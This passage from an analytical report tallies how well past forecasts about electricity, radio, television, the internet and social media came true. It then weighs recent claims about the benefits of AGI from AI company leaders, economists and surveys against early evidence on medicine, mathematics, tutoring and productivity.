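Three of the verdicts are provisional. The verdict on relationships rests on trials in which people quit individually and only for weeks, and the Australian and Bradford studies may change it. The verdict on understanding rests mainly on evidence from the United States, where results differ between platforms. The verdict on government is provisional because Zuckerberg said that governments would become more responsive "over time", and the trend could still reverse, although nearly 15 years is a fair test.

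| Claim | Forecaster | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet would be mostly positive for participants' relationships by 2020 | 85 per cent of participants, 2009–10 | In 2018, 88 per cent of American users called it mostly good for them | Delivered |
| This would "only grow more true" | The same participants | The claim has no end date | Cannot be scored |
| Uprisings would gain a net advantage over authoritarian governments | Shirky, 2009 | Protest became easier, but a smaller share of campaigns succeeded | Not delivered |
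| Online mobilisation would eventually end autocracy in Iran | Diamond, 2010 | The claim has no date | Cannot be scored |
| Social media would strengthen civil society over decades | Shirky, 2011 | The claim has no measure, and too little time has passed | Cannot be scored |
| Internet access would free a society | Ghonim, 2011 | Egypt returned to military-backed rule | Not delivered |
| People would have more and stronger relationships | Zuckerberg, 2012 | People who left Facebook saw more of friends and family | Not delivered (provisional) |
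| People would see more diverse perspectives | Zuckerberg, 2012 | Users saw some content from the other side, but far more from their own | Delivered late or in part |
| People would understand one another better | Zuckerberg, 2012 | Experiments found no effect or some harm | Not delivered (provisional) |
| Governments would become more accountable and responsive | Zuckerberg, 2012 | Some scandals came to light, but political freedom declined | Not delivered (provisional) |
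| Leaders in all countries would defend online rights | Zuckerberg, 2012 | Internet freedom fell every year | Not delivered |
| Wider access would create 140 million jobs and lift 160 million people out of extreme poverty | Deloitte for Facebook, 2014 | Africa remained far below the level of access assumed | Condition not met |
| Access for everyone would lift 500 million people out of poverty | PwC for Facebook, 2016 | More than 2 billion people are still offline | Condition not met |

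## The errors that recur across the five technologies

The verdict tables for electricity, radio, television, the internet and social media contain 82 claims.

| Technology | Delivered | Delivered late or in part | Not delivered | Condition not met | Cannot be scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| Radio | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Television | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
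| Internet | 1 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Social media | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| All | 5 | 21 | 28 | 9 | 19 | 82 |

Only five claims came true in full. Nine depended on a step that nobody took, and 19 were too vague or had too little evidence to score. Of the remaining 54 claims, slightly under half (26) came true at least in part.

This sample is small. One scorer picked the claims, largely from forecasts that people had remembered or reprinted, and graded them alone. The claims also overlap, since Edison, Pinchot, Marconi, Sarnoff and Zuckerberg made 22 of them. The count can show which kinds of claim did badly in this sample, but not how often benefit forecasts in general come true.

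The next table sorts the same claims by kind of benefit. "Educational" includes culture and intelligence. Claims about relations between nations count as political, and those about people's relationships and attitudes to one another count as psychological.

| Kind of benefit | Delivered | Delivered late or in part | Not delivered | Condition not met | Cannot be scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
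| Material | 2 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 34 |
| Educational | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Political | 0 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| Psychological | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Political promises came true least often, by a wide margin. Among promises that can be tested, 2 of 13 political ones came true at least in part, compared with 13 of 20 material ones, 7 of 14 educational ones and 4 of 7 psychological ones. Three of the political failures were close calls (Gore on participation, Shirky on uprisings and Zuckerberg on accountability). Counting all three as partial successes would raise the political score to 5 of 13, still the lowest.

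Forecasters also seem to have got worse over time, getting 8 of 11 claims right about electricity but 2 of 8 about social media. Most of that decline probably comes from a change in what they were predicting, since every electricity claim was about material effects and every testable social media claim was about political or psychological ones.

### Adoption, effects and delay

Wise found that forecasts of technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. People may also foresee adoption better than effects, but we can't test this with the tables because nearly all the claims in them are about effects. Among the adoption forecasts mentioned alongside those claims, Cerf's and Clinton's were close on the number of internet users. Negroponte's was far too high, as was the Sloan Commission's for cable, though both had the direction right. Clinton's speech is the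 clearest example of adoption being foreseen better than effects, because he was right about how many Chinese people would go online but wrong about what would follow.

The evidence that people expect benefits too soon is better, though it has gaps. Of the 26 claims that came true at least in part, 21 came true late or incompletely, but most had no date, so we can't measure how late they were. The dates that were given were usually too early. In 1935, *Short Wave Craft* predicted practical television within a year or two, but broadcast courses for credit didn't begin until 1957. Steinmetz was an exception, because he allowed until 2021 for homes that stay at an even temperature, and most American homes had air conditioning by the 1980s. Fye and colleagues found that predicted dates for new devices were too late as often as too early, so the tendency to expect things too soon may apply mainly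 to benefits.

### Control, harms and uneven gains

About ten of the 28 failures happened because of who controlled the technology or paid for it. Marconi thought wireless would end war, but armies and navies used it to fight. Advertisers outbid lecturers for radio time. Barlow, Clinton and Ghonim expected the internet to free people whose governments then censored it or jailed its users. These forecasters all treated a likely use of the technology as a property of the technology itself.

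Some forecasters avoided this mistake. Pinchot said that electricity would bring a freer civilisation only under public control, and Smith said that two-way cable needed a national commitment. Both therefore appear under "condition not met", along with forecasters whose conditions did not concern control.

The count cannot show whether forecasters ignored harms, because the verdicts leave harms out. The verdict of "delivered" for lighter housework, for example, ignores the infants who died from coal smoke. Some promoters did foresee harms. Sarnoff's warnings about propaganda and showmanship on television have arguably proved more accurate than most of his promises.

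Forecasters also tended to describe a benefit for some people as a benefit for everyone. At least six of the 21 late or partial successes, including broadcast lectures, working from home and free online courses, fell short mainly because they reached only some of the intended people. In one case, some people gained at others' expense, because the extra relief money that went to American counties with more radios came out of the share of counties with fewer.

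A count of forecasts leaves out benefits that nobody forecast. Gooday points out that few people in 1880 expected the telephone to carry long private conversations. Its early owners used it to listen to operas and send spoken telegrams, and Edison meant the phonograph mainly for office dictation. Later examples of unforeseen benefits include Brazilian soap operas and free online maps. The count therefore understates what the technologies were worth, though it may still be a fair measure of how accurate the forecasters were.

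### Amara's law

Technologists often summarise such errors with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting group. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his remark to 1978, while Farnam Street's *Gates’ Law* puts it in the 1960s and describes its origin as unclear. The idea is probably older than Amara's version, since the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider printed a similar saying in 1965 and already called it a "modern maxim".

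Licklider's version is easier to test than Amara's because it contrasts one year with "five or ten years". Amara's gives no lengths of time, so anyone defending a failed forecast can reply that the long run has not arrived yet.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers an economic explanation for both halves. In the short run, inventors overlook obstacles such as purchasing rules, training, and staff who like their old routines. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, won over dentists only after learning that they wanted coloured overlays to show reluctant patients. In the long run, many firms and users experiment separately, and their changes build on one another in ways nobody could have planned. Digital music went through both stages. Small audio files worked well in the 1990s, but there were no licences or convenient ways to pay, and it took about two decades for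 subscription streaming to reorganise the industry.

Factory electrification fits the law well, because the large gains came some forty years after the first power stations and depended on layouts that early buyers had not imagined. Working from home fits too, but many cases don't. Twelve of the 28 failed forecasts are more than 60 years old, which is a long run by most standards. Two of them, Scott's forecasts about remote study and distant libraries, eventually came true through the internet. The other ten, including wireless power for every home, unmetered electricity and the end of war, have not come true.

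In a few cases, people instead underestimated the short-run effects and overestimated the long-run ones. Almost nobody foresaw the productivity surge of the late 1990s, and economists who had seen it went on to project growth about twice as fast as what followed. The Arab uprisings of 2011 toppled governments within weeks, but most of the hopes for them failed within a few years.

The law probably seems more accurate than it is because people apply it to technologies that succeeded, and not to ones that never arrived, such as undersea cities. It also covers all effects, including harmful ones. Entertainment television affected elections more in the long run than its promoters imagined, and few of them would have called those effects a benefit.

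### Forecasters with something to sell

In this sample, people with money at stake forecast about as well as everyone else. Inventors, manufacturers, broadcasters and company founders made 22 of the testable claims, and 10 came at least partly true, compared with 16 of the 32 made by other forecasters. If one more of the 22 had been judged at least partly true, the two rates would be equal.

The subject of a promise mattered more than who made it:

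| | Material claims at least partly true | Other claims at least partly true |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with money at stake | 7 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Everyone else | 6 of 8 | 10 of 24 |

"Everyone else" is a poor stand-in for disinterested people, however, because it includes politicians promoting their own plans, campaigners, and internet experts who had built careers on the technology. The verdicts also do not measure how far a forecast missed, so a seller's tenfold exaggeration gets the same "not delivered" as an academic's slightly too hopeful forecast. The sample suggests that having nothing to sell is weak protection against error, but it gives no reason to trust sellers.

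*From Here to Banality* (Mosco, 2002) quotes the president of General Electric, which had a large stake in broadcasting, predicting that radio would bring perpetual peace. Marconi thought so too. The Episcopal bishop of Washington, who had no commercial stake in radio, also expected it to help make the twentieth century an age of brotherhood.

### Why the forecasts repeat

The hope that better communication would bring peace is older than radio. In 1858 the British ambassador toasted the transatlantic telegraph for "removing causes of misunderstanding", and people later said much the same of radio and television. Mosco blames historical amnesia for the repetition. People want to live at a turning point, so they forget that their grandparents thought they were living at one too. They forget more easily because they quickly get used to new technology. In 1880 a single arc lamp in a shop window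 drew a crowd, but by the late 1890s people hardly noticed electric signs.

James Carey and John Quirk gave a different explanation in two essays from the early 1970s that appear in Carey's *Communication as Culture* (2009). They argued that each failed promise helps to produce the next. Many Americans before the Civil War expected steam power to give them factories without Europe's slums. When the slums came anyway, people transferred the promise to electricity, which they expected to undo steam's damage. The German industrialist Werner von Siemens expected electric power to let small workshops compete with factories. In 1936 Franklin Roosevelt was still telling a conference that industry stayed concentrated out of "sheer inertia". Reformers blamed each disappointment on the old machine or its owners and rarely doubted that a machine could do the job.

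Carey and Quirk also argued that private power companies and governments gained from such talk. The companies described themselves as builders of a new civilisation, so persuasively that even the *New Republic* was reluctant to criticise them until the Depression. Governments gained because promises of a bright future distract people from present quarrels. Speakers at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 looked ahead to the next century of progress while the country was in a depression, with labour unrest in the coalfields and federal troops in the South.

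Carey and Quirk argued that public ownership did not solve the problem. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that built dams and power stations in a poor part of the South, promised the region a new kind of civilisation and, within a decade, electricity so cheap that people would hardly count the cost. Carey and Quirk concluded that the TVA became an ordinary bureaucracy, close to the electrical industry and accused of destructive strip mining. Their conclusion is a little harsh, since Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found in 2014 that the programme brought the region factory jobs that lasted long after the federal subsidies ended. But better jobs are a material gain, and the promise of a more democratic way of life fared much worse, as it did elsewhere.

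Both accounts rely on selected quotations, and neither measures how many people believed the promises. Carey and Quirk themselves forecast that electronic technology would favour central control and that only politics could restrain it. Chinese censorship fits this forecast, but the spread of American industry and housing out of the cities fits it less well.

Mosco's amnesia has a bigger problem, which is that several people remembered. In 1995 Todd Lappin wrote an article for *Wired*, now in an archive at Elon University, that quoted a hopeful speech about a new way to reach millions of people. Readers might have guessed that the speaker was Al Gore or Newt Gingrich. In fact it was Herbert Hoover, talking about radio in 1924. Lappin recalled that amateurs had once run radio as a two-way medium, and asked whether mass marketers would take over the internet within a decade or so. (Advertisers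 did come to pay for much of it, though ordinary users kept their ability to publish.)

Others saw the pattern too:

- The sociologist Tom Forester wrote in 1992, in a passage also kept by Elon University, that video recorders, home faxes and portable phones had left home life basically the same, and that experimental "homes of the future" had left buyers cold.
- *Wired Words* compared the hopes for cable television between 1968 and 1974 with those for the information highway between 1992 and 1995.
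- Spinelli (1996), in *Radio Lessons for the Internet*, found people expecting the same three things of radio and the internet: democracy, equal education and a sense of community.

Even writers who knew this history thought the next technology might be different. Lappin suggested that radio may have been the wrong technology and that the web might be the right one. *Wired Words* also left open the possibility that the internet would break the cycle. Carey and Quirk explain this better than Mosco does, since people can remember that the last technology failed and still have faith in the next.

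### Forecasts that help to bring about their own success

Forecasts can also attract the money and customers that a technology needs. Gooday reads the electrical forecasts of the 1880s and 1890s as attempts at self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1890 Arthur Kennelly, Edison's senior electrician, told magazine readers about electric burglar alarms, carpet sweepers and a small train that would bring dishes to the table. Edison's company needed people to want electricity for more than light. Many such devices reached ordinary homes, and Gooday counts that as success. He also objects to scoring old forecasts, because he doesn't think historians should be "awarding points for clairvoyance". His objection is fair if the question is why Kennelly wrote the article, but a reader deciding whether to believe a new forecast needs to know how the old ones turned out.

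A forecast can lead people to buy a technology, but it has much less influence over what happens once they own it. RAND's forecast of savings helped make the case for electronic medical records, which nearly every American hospital then adopted, but the savings did not follow. This difference in influence would make forecasts of adoption look more accurate than forecasts of effects, even if forecasters were no better at predicting adoption.

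Investors can also put too much faith in forecasts. Mosco argues that myths about the internet fed the late-1990s boom in technology shares, and that telecommunications firms built networks assuming customers would come. By September 2002 almost all American families could get a fast connection, but many saw no reason to pay extra for one. By then the industry had lost some 500,000 jobs in the United States.

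### The pessimists

The astronomer Clifford Stoll is probably the best-known pessimist about the internet. In *Newsweek* in February 1995 he wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no computer network would "change the way government works" (the passage is in the Elon University archive). Stoll had been online for two decades and was arguing against people who thought the internet would solve society's problems. He did not predict that the internet would fail, although The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, which reprints the whole article, presents it that way.

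Clifford Stoll was badly wrong in 1995 about commerce and the press. He scoffed at Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and Amazon opened to the public that July. He thought online shopping could not work without salespeople or a safe way to pay, but online shops now take about a sixth of American retail sales. He was largely right about schools, as the trials of classroom connections and laptops showed. His claim that no computer network would change the way government works was too sweeping, since electronic invoices cut the cost of an Indian jobs programme, but he was right to doubt that networks would make government more democratic.

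Stoll's mistakes mirror those of the optimists. He judged the internet by the equipment of 1995, when he searched for 15 minutes without finding the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, and he assumed it would stay that clumsy. He has since cheerfully admitted the error.

The economist Paul Krugman made a similar mistake in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (June 1998). He began with a sound criticism of over-optimism, judging that only about a third of Kahn and Wiener's 100 "very likely" innovations had happened. (Albright's panel later put the number at about 45.) He then made his own predictions, including that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's".

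Krugman based his forecast partly on a flaw in Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows in proportion to the number of possible connections between its users. A network of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the connections. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other, so most of the connections are worthless. That is a good reason to think a network's value grows more slowly than the law implies, but not to expect people to stop joining, because each new user needs only a few worthwhile connections. About a billion people were online by 2005.

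His other predictions were mixed. He expected productivity growth to drop sharply in 1998, but it rose. He expected inflation to exceed 3 per cent in 1999, but it stayed below that. He was right that oil or food prices would surge within 20 years, as both did in 2007 and 2008. He might have judged the internet better from his own count of Kahn and Wiener's list, since he had noticed that their successes were mainly in information processing.

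About 25 years later Krugman conceded that he had been wrong about the internet's growth but maintained that the productivity figures supported the sceptics. Productivity growth measured over 10-year periods rose only modestly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and growth measured over 25-year periods shows no great boom after the internet arrived. He has a point against people who said the internet would change everything. His comparison of the internet with the fax machine is much harder to defend, given how much people value search engines, email and maps.

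Pessimists were more accurate about politics. Stewart Baker expected governments to look for ways to control the internet, Morozov expected police to use it against protesters, and most of the experts surveyed in 2007–08 doubted that it would make people more tolerant. These are also selected examples, but they fit the pooled count, in which hopeful political forecasts were the least accurate.

Fears about children recur especially regularly. The psychologist Amy Orben calls this the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A new technology alarms parents, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch. Before they have solid results, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead. In a passage quoted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, Orben urges psychologists to ask whether their part in these cycles brings "a net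 benefit to society".

People have long feared that new technology harms the young. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) cites Socrates' belief that writing would make learners forgetful, and reports that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have experience with it themselves. Some of these fears were excessive. Early American television, for instance, did not measurably lower the test scores of children who watched it before starting school.

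But a fear that fades may still have been right. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, in which people worried at first and then adapted. They may have adapted because the danger was small, or because they got used to having less privacy. The evidence that Facebook made some college students more depressed came years after most students had accepted it as part of ordinary life.

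## Claims about the benefits of AGI up to December 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies now make promises as large as Marconi's or Sarnoff's. Most concern health and prosperity and have target dates in the 2030s or later. A few have earlier dates, and the target dates for several older forecasts about medical AI and self-driving cars have already passed.

### Promises from the heads of AI companies

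Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most detailed claims in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" first exists. He prefers that term to AGI, and uses it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026.

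Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He says a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent is the main limit, and that with many more talented researchers, human or artificial, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

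Amodei's argument is weaker when it moves from making discoveries to treating patients. He grants that cells grow at a fixed speed and that human trials often take years, but he expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time.

McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, lists the cures Amodei imagines, which include the elimination of most cancers. Amodei thought cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, and noted that death rates had been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years. To manage it in ten, death rates would have to fall by 26 per cent every year:

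1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

He was much less confident about politics and saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace. His caution fits the record of the older technologies, for which promises of political benefits failed most often.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has promised as much in less detail. Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from the essay's publication in September 2024 falls in December 2032. Capital Brief quotes his list of triumphs that would "eventually become commonplace", including fixing the climate and discovering all of physics. Nobody can score these predictions because "eventually" sets no deadline. Altman also attached a condition to his promise of prosperity, warning that computing power must become cheaper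 or AI could lead to wars and become a tool for rich people, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman expected systems that could find novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. With abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", he wrote, people could in theory have anything else. Good governance is too vague a condition to excuse the forecast if it fails, unlike Pinchot's detailed plan for a regulated grid. Altman also thought "intelligence too cheap to meter" was well within grasp, much as Steinmetz had forecast for electricity in 1921. OpenAI still charges software developers by the amount of text its models process.

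Altman has not claimed that everyone will gain automatically. In another essay, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely*, he wrote that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) goes further, arguing that small policy changes won't be enough on the way to superintelligence.

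Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. In April 2025 he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He also foresaw "radical abundance", meaning an end to scarcity. In September 2025 he said he would like to see drug discovery take months instead of years "in the next couple of years", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025). By February 2026 he was describing a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years (Fortune, 2026), a vaguer and more distant prospect than the end of disease within a decade.

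All three men have large financial stakes in AI. Amodei wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they discuss them. The table pairs the three men's main claims with tests that could settle them.

| Claim | Condition | Test | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of medical progress in 5–10 years (Amodei, 2024) | Powerful AI exists | Age-adjusted cancer deaths fall by about 95 per cent | 2031–36, if the clock starts at the end of 2026 |
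| "Massive prosperity" (Altman, 2024) | Computing power becomes cheap | Median income, after inflation, far exceeds its earlier trend in rich and poor countries | No date |
| Abundant intelligence and energy (Altman, 2025) | "Good governance" | Electricity costs households a small fraction of its 2025 price | End of 2039 |
| End of disease within reach (Hassabis, April 2025) | None reported | Death rates from the main diseases fall towards zero | 2035 |
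| Drug discovery in months (Hassabis, September 2025) | None reported | Median time from choosing a biological target to a drug ready for human trials, across all of a company's projects | About September 2027 |

The phrase "within reach" makes Hassabis's claim harder to disprove, because a defender could say in 2035 that the end of disease was still only just out of reach. Amodei's forecast has a similar problem because its timeline starts when AI meets his definition. AI already meets parts of that definition, such as proving unsolved theorems, but people could argue for years about when it met all of them.

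Altman's forecast for 2026 came true in September of that year, when OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. His forecast was about technology and was not in itself a claim about benefits.

### Growth forecasts from Acemoglu to explosive growth

Economists' forecasts differ by far more than the company leaders' do. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work tasks, and that using it would pay within ten years in about 23 per cent of those. Experiments with AI assistants suggested that it would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 14.4 per cent:

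gain in total factor productivity = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66 per cent over ten years

That is less than 0.07 per cent a year. The result depends heavily on the first two numbers. If AI were profitable to use in half of all tasks, the same method would give about 7 per cent, which is also the rise in world GDP that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023. Acemoglu now seems to have been too cautious in basing his inputs on AI from 2023 and earlier, and in leaving out new scientific discoveries, which he thought were unlikely to matter much within ten years.

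Models in which AI can do every job give an entirely different answer. Extra machines normally bring diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do the people's work too, this limit disappears. In the simplest version of the model:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

The United States today produces roughly 30 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. If that rose to a dollar, people reinvested a quarter of output, and 5 per cent of the machines wore out each year, the economy would grow by 20 per cent a year, and faster still if AI kept improving the machines. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy reviewed such models in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year,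 enough to double it in under three years, at some point this century.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why this might not happen. If the economy needs many kinds of work and one kind can't easily replace another, the tasks that AI can't speed up hold back everything else. Take the extreme case in which production always needs tasks in fixed proportions, and let *s* be the share of costs that AI reduces to zero. Output can then rise at most by a factor of

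1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If AI made half of the economy's work free, output would only double, but if it made 95 per cent free, output would rise twentyfold. Explosive growth therefore depends on AI taking over nearly all work, including physical work.

Even very fast growth is not a benefit to most people unless it reaches them, and GDP would not show whether it had.

### Surveys of economists, forecasters and the public

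Most economists expect growth closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to Davidson's. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, surveyed economists, AI researchers, skilled forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The typical economist expected much more capable AI by 2030 but growth close to its historical rate. Even if AI progressed rapidly, economists forecast growth of only about 3 to 4 per cent a year.

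Pew Research Center asked a broader question in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of about 1,000 AI experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts were most hopeful about medical care, where 84 per cent expected a positive effect. Like Amodei, they were much less hopeful about politics, and only 11 per cent expected a positive effect on elections.

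### Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of predictions with the results in October 2026. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18.

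| What people forecast | Forecast | Result | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 | Technology |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 | Technology |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 | Technology |
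| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 | Technology |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 per cent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent | Adoption |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Adoption |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet | Effect |

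None of these items measures a social benefit. Revenue is some evidence that customers find AI useful, but the buyers include companies betting on gains that may not come. The only forecasts of AI's effects were about GDP and employment, and the people who expected little change were right. Todd's result is therefore a good reason to take seriously what company leaders say about the next model, but it doesn't show how far to believe them about disease or poverty.

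Todd also graded his own predictions and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had something to gain from the conclusion. But he criticised his own forecast that AI had only a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027, calling it "woefully off".

### Medicine, weather and mathematics

Hassabis's and Amodei's promises about medicine depend on AI-designed drugs working in patients. The most advanced of these drugs is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in what it called the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug designed with generative AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before a company seeks approval.

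The Chinese financial news site Jinrongjie reports that 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Doctors will measure how quickly patients lose lung capacity. An earlier trial was encouraging, but it had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20.

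Rentosertib is evidence of a capability, and it could become evidence of a benefit if the trial succeeds. Insilico took only about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, which it reached in early 2021. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years from now if all goes well. The whole process would then have taken about ten years, most of it after that point, which is close to the figure Hassabis gave for an ordinary drug.

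Better diagnosis could help patients sooner than new drugs could, because it doesn't require developing a new molecule. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The system imitates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests one at a time and challenge one another.

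Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), adds that the set had 304 hard cases and that physicians without references got only 22 per cent right. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle such cases in a real hospital. The comparison with generalists therefore probably overstates the gain for patients who can see a specialist, though the objection matters less where there are no specialists. The simulation shows a strong capability, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

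Weather forecasters have gone a step further and adopted AI. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In November 2026 the news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day's warning could save lives if officials order evacuations earlier and people leave. Of the recent advances, this one seems the most likely to bring a wide benefit soon, though nobody has yet counted how many people it has helped.

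The mathematical proofs are the furthest from daily life. By October 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other open problems, which is overwhelming evidence of an ability that most researchers had not expected for decades. Engineers already simulate fluid flow well enough to design aircraft, so a proof about the equations won't make flying safer or cheaper any time soon. The case for an indirect benefit is stronger, because a system that can solve such problems may also speed up research that does affect people.

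### Learning and everyday use

Some studies measure benefits to people directly. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues randomly assigned secondary pupils to after-school sessions with a chatbot tutor and a teacher in the room. After six weeks, those pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others, according to *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). The other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra study time.

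Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that AI tutoring can harm learning when it is less carefully designed. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Turkish high school pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems while using it. When they later took an exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. *Sesame Street* and radio lessons in Nicaragua also worked because they were designed to teach.

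Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to value everyday use by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Based on 82 million adult users, they estimated the consumer surplus at about $97 billion for 2024, or roughly 0.3 per cent of GDP. The method has the same weakness here as it does for search engines, because it measures the loss from giving up a tool that people have come to rely on.

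### Effects on the American economy

Spending on data centres, which newspapers often treat as proof that AI is already making Americans richer, had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Jason Furman, once President Obama's chief economic adviser, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the AI boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. The estimate rises to 0.6 per cent if one includes the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

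Neither figure measures a benefit of using AI, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the machines inside them do anything useful. The growth forecasts are about productivity, and Furman calls the signs of an effect on it "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reached much the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They found that American productivity growth had picked up, but for reasons that mostly predated generative AI. AI use was growing fast among firms and consumers, though most firms used it little or not at all. The researchers still thought large and lasting effects on productivity were likely. The economist Jared Bernstein thought so too in Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), although he described the investment boom as probably a bubble.

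Small effects after four years are only weak evidence against optimistic forecasts. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, and ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. Acemoglu's estimate also can't be checked until 2034, because the gain he predicts is too small to detect in yearly figures.

### Older AI forecasts that are now due

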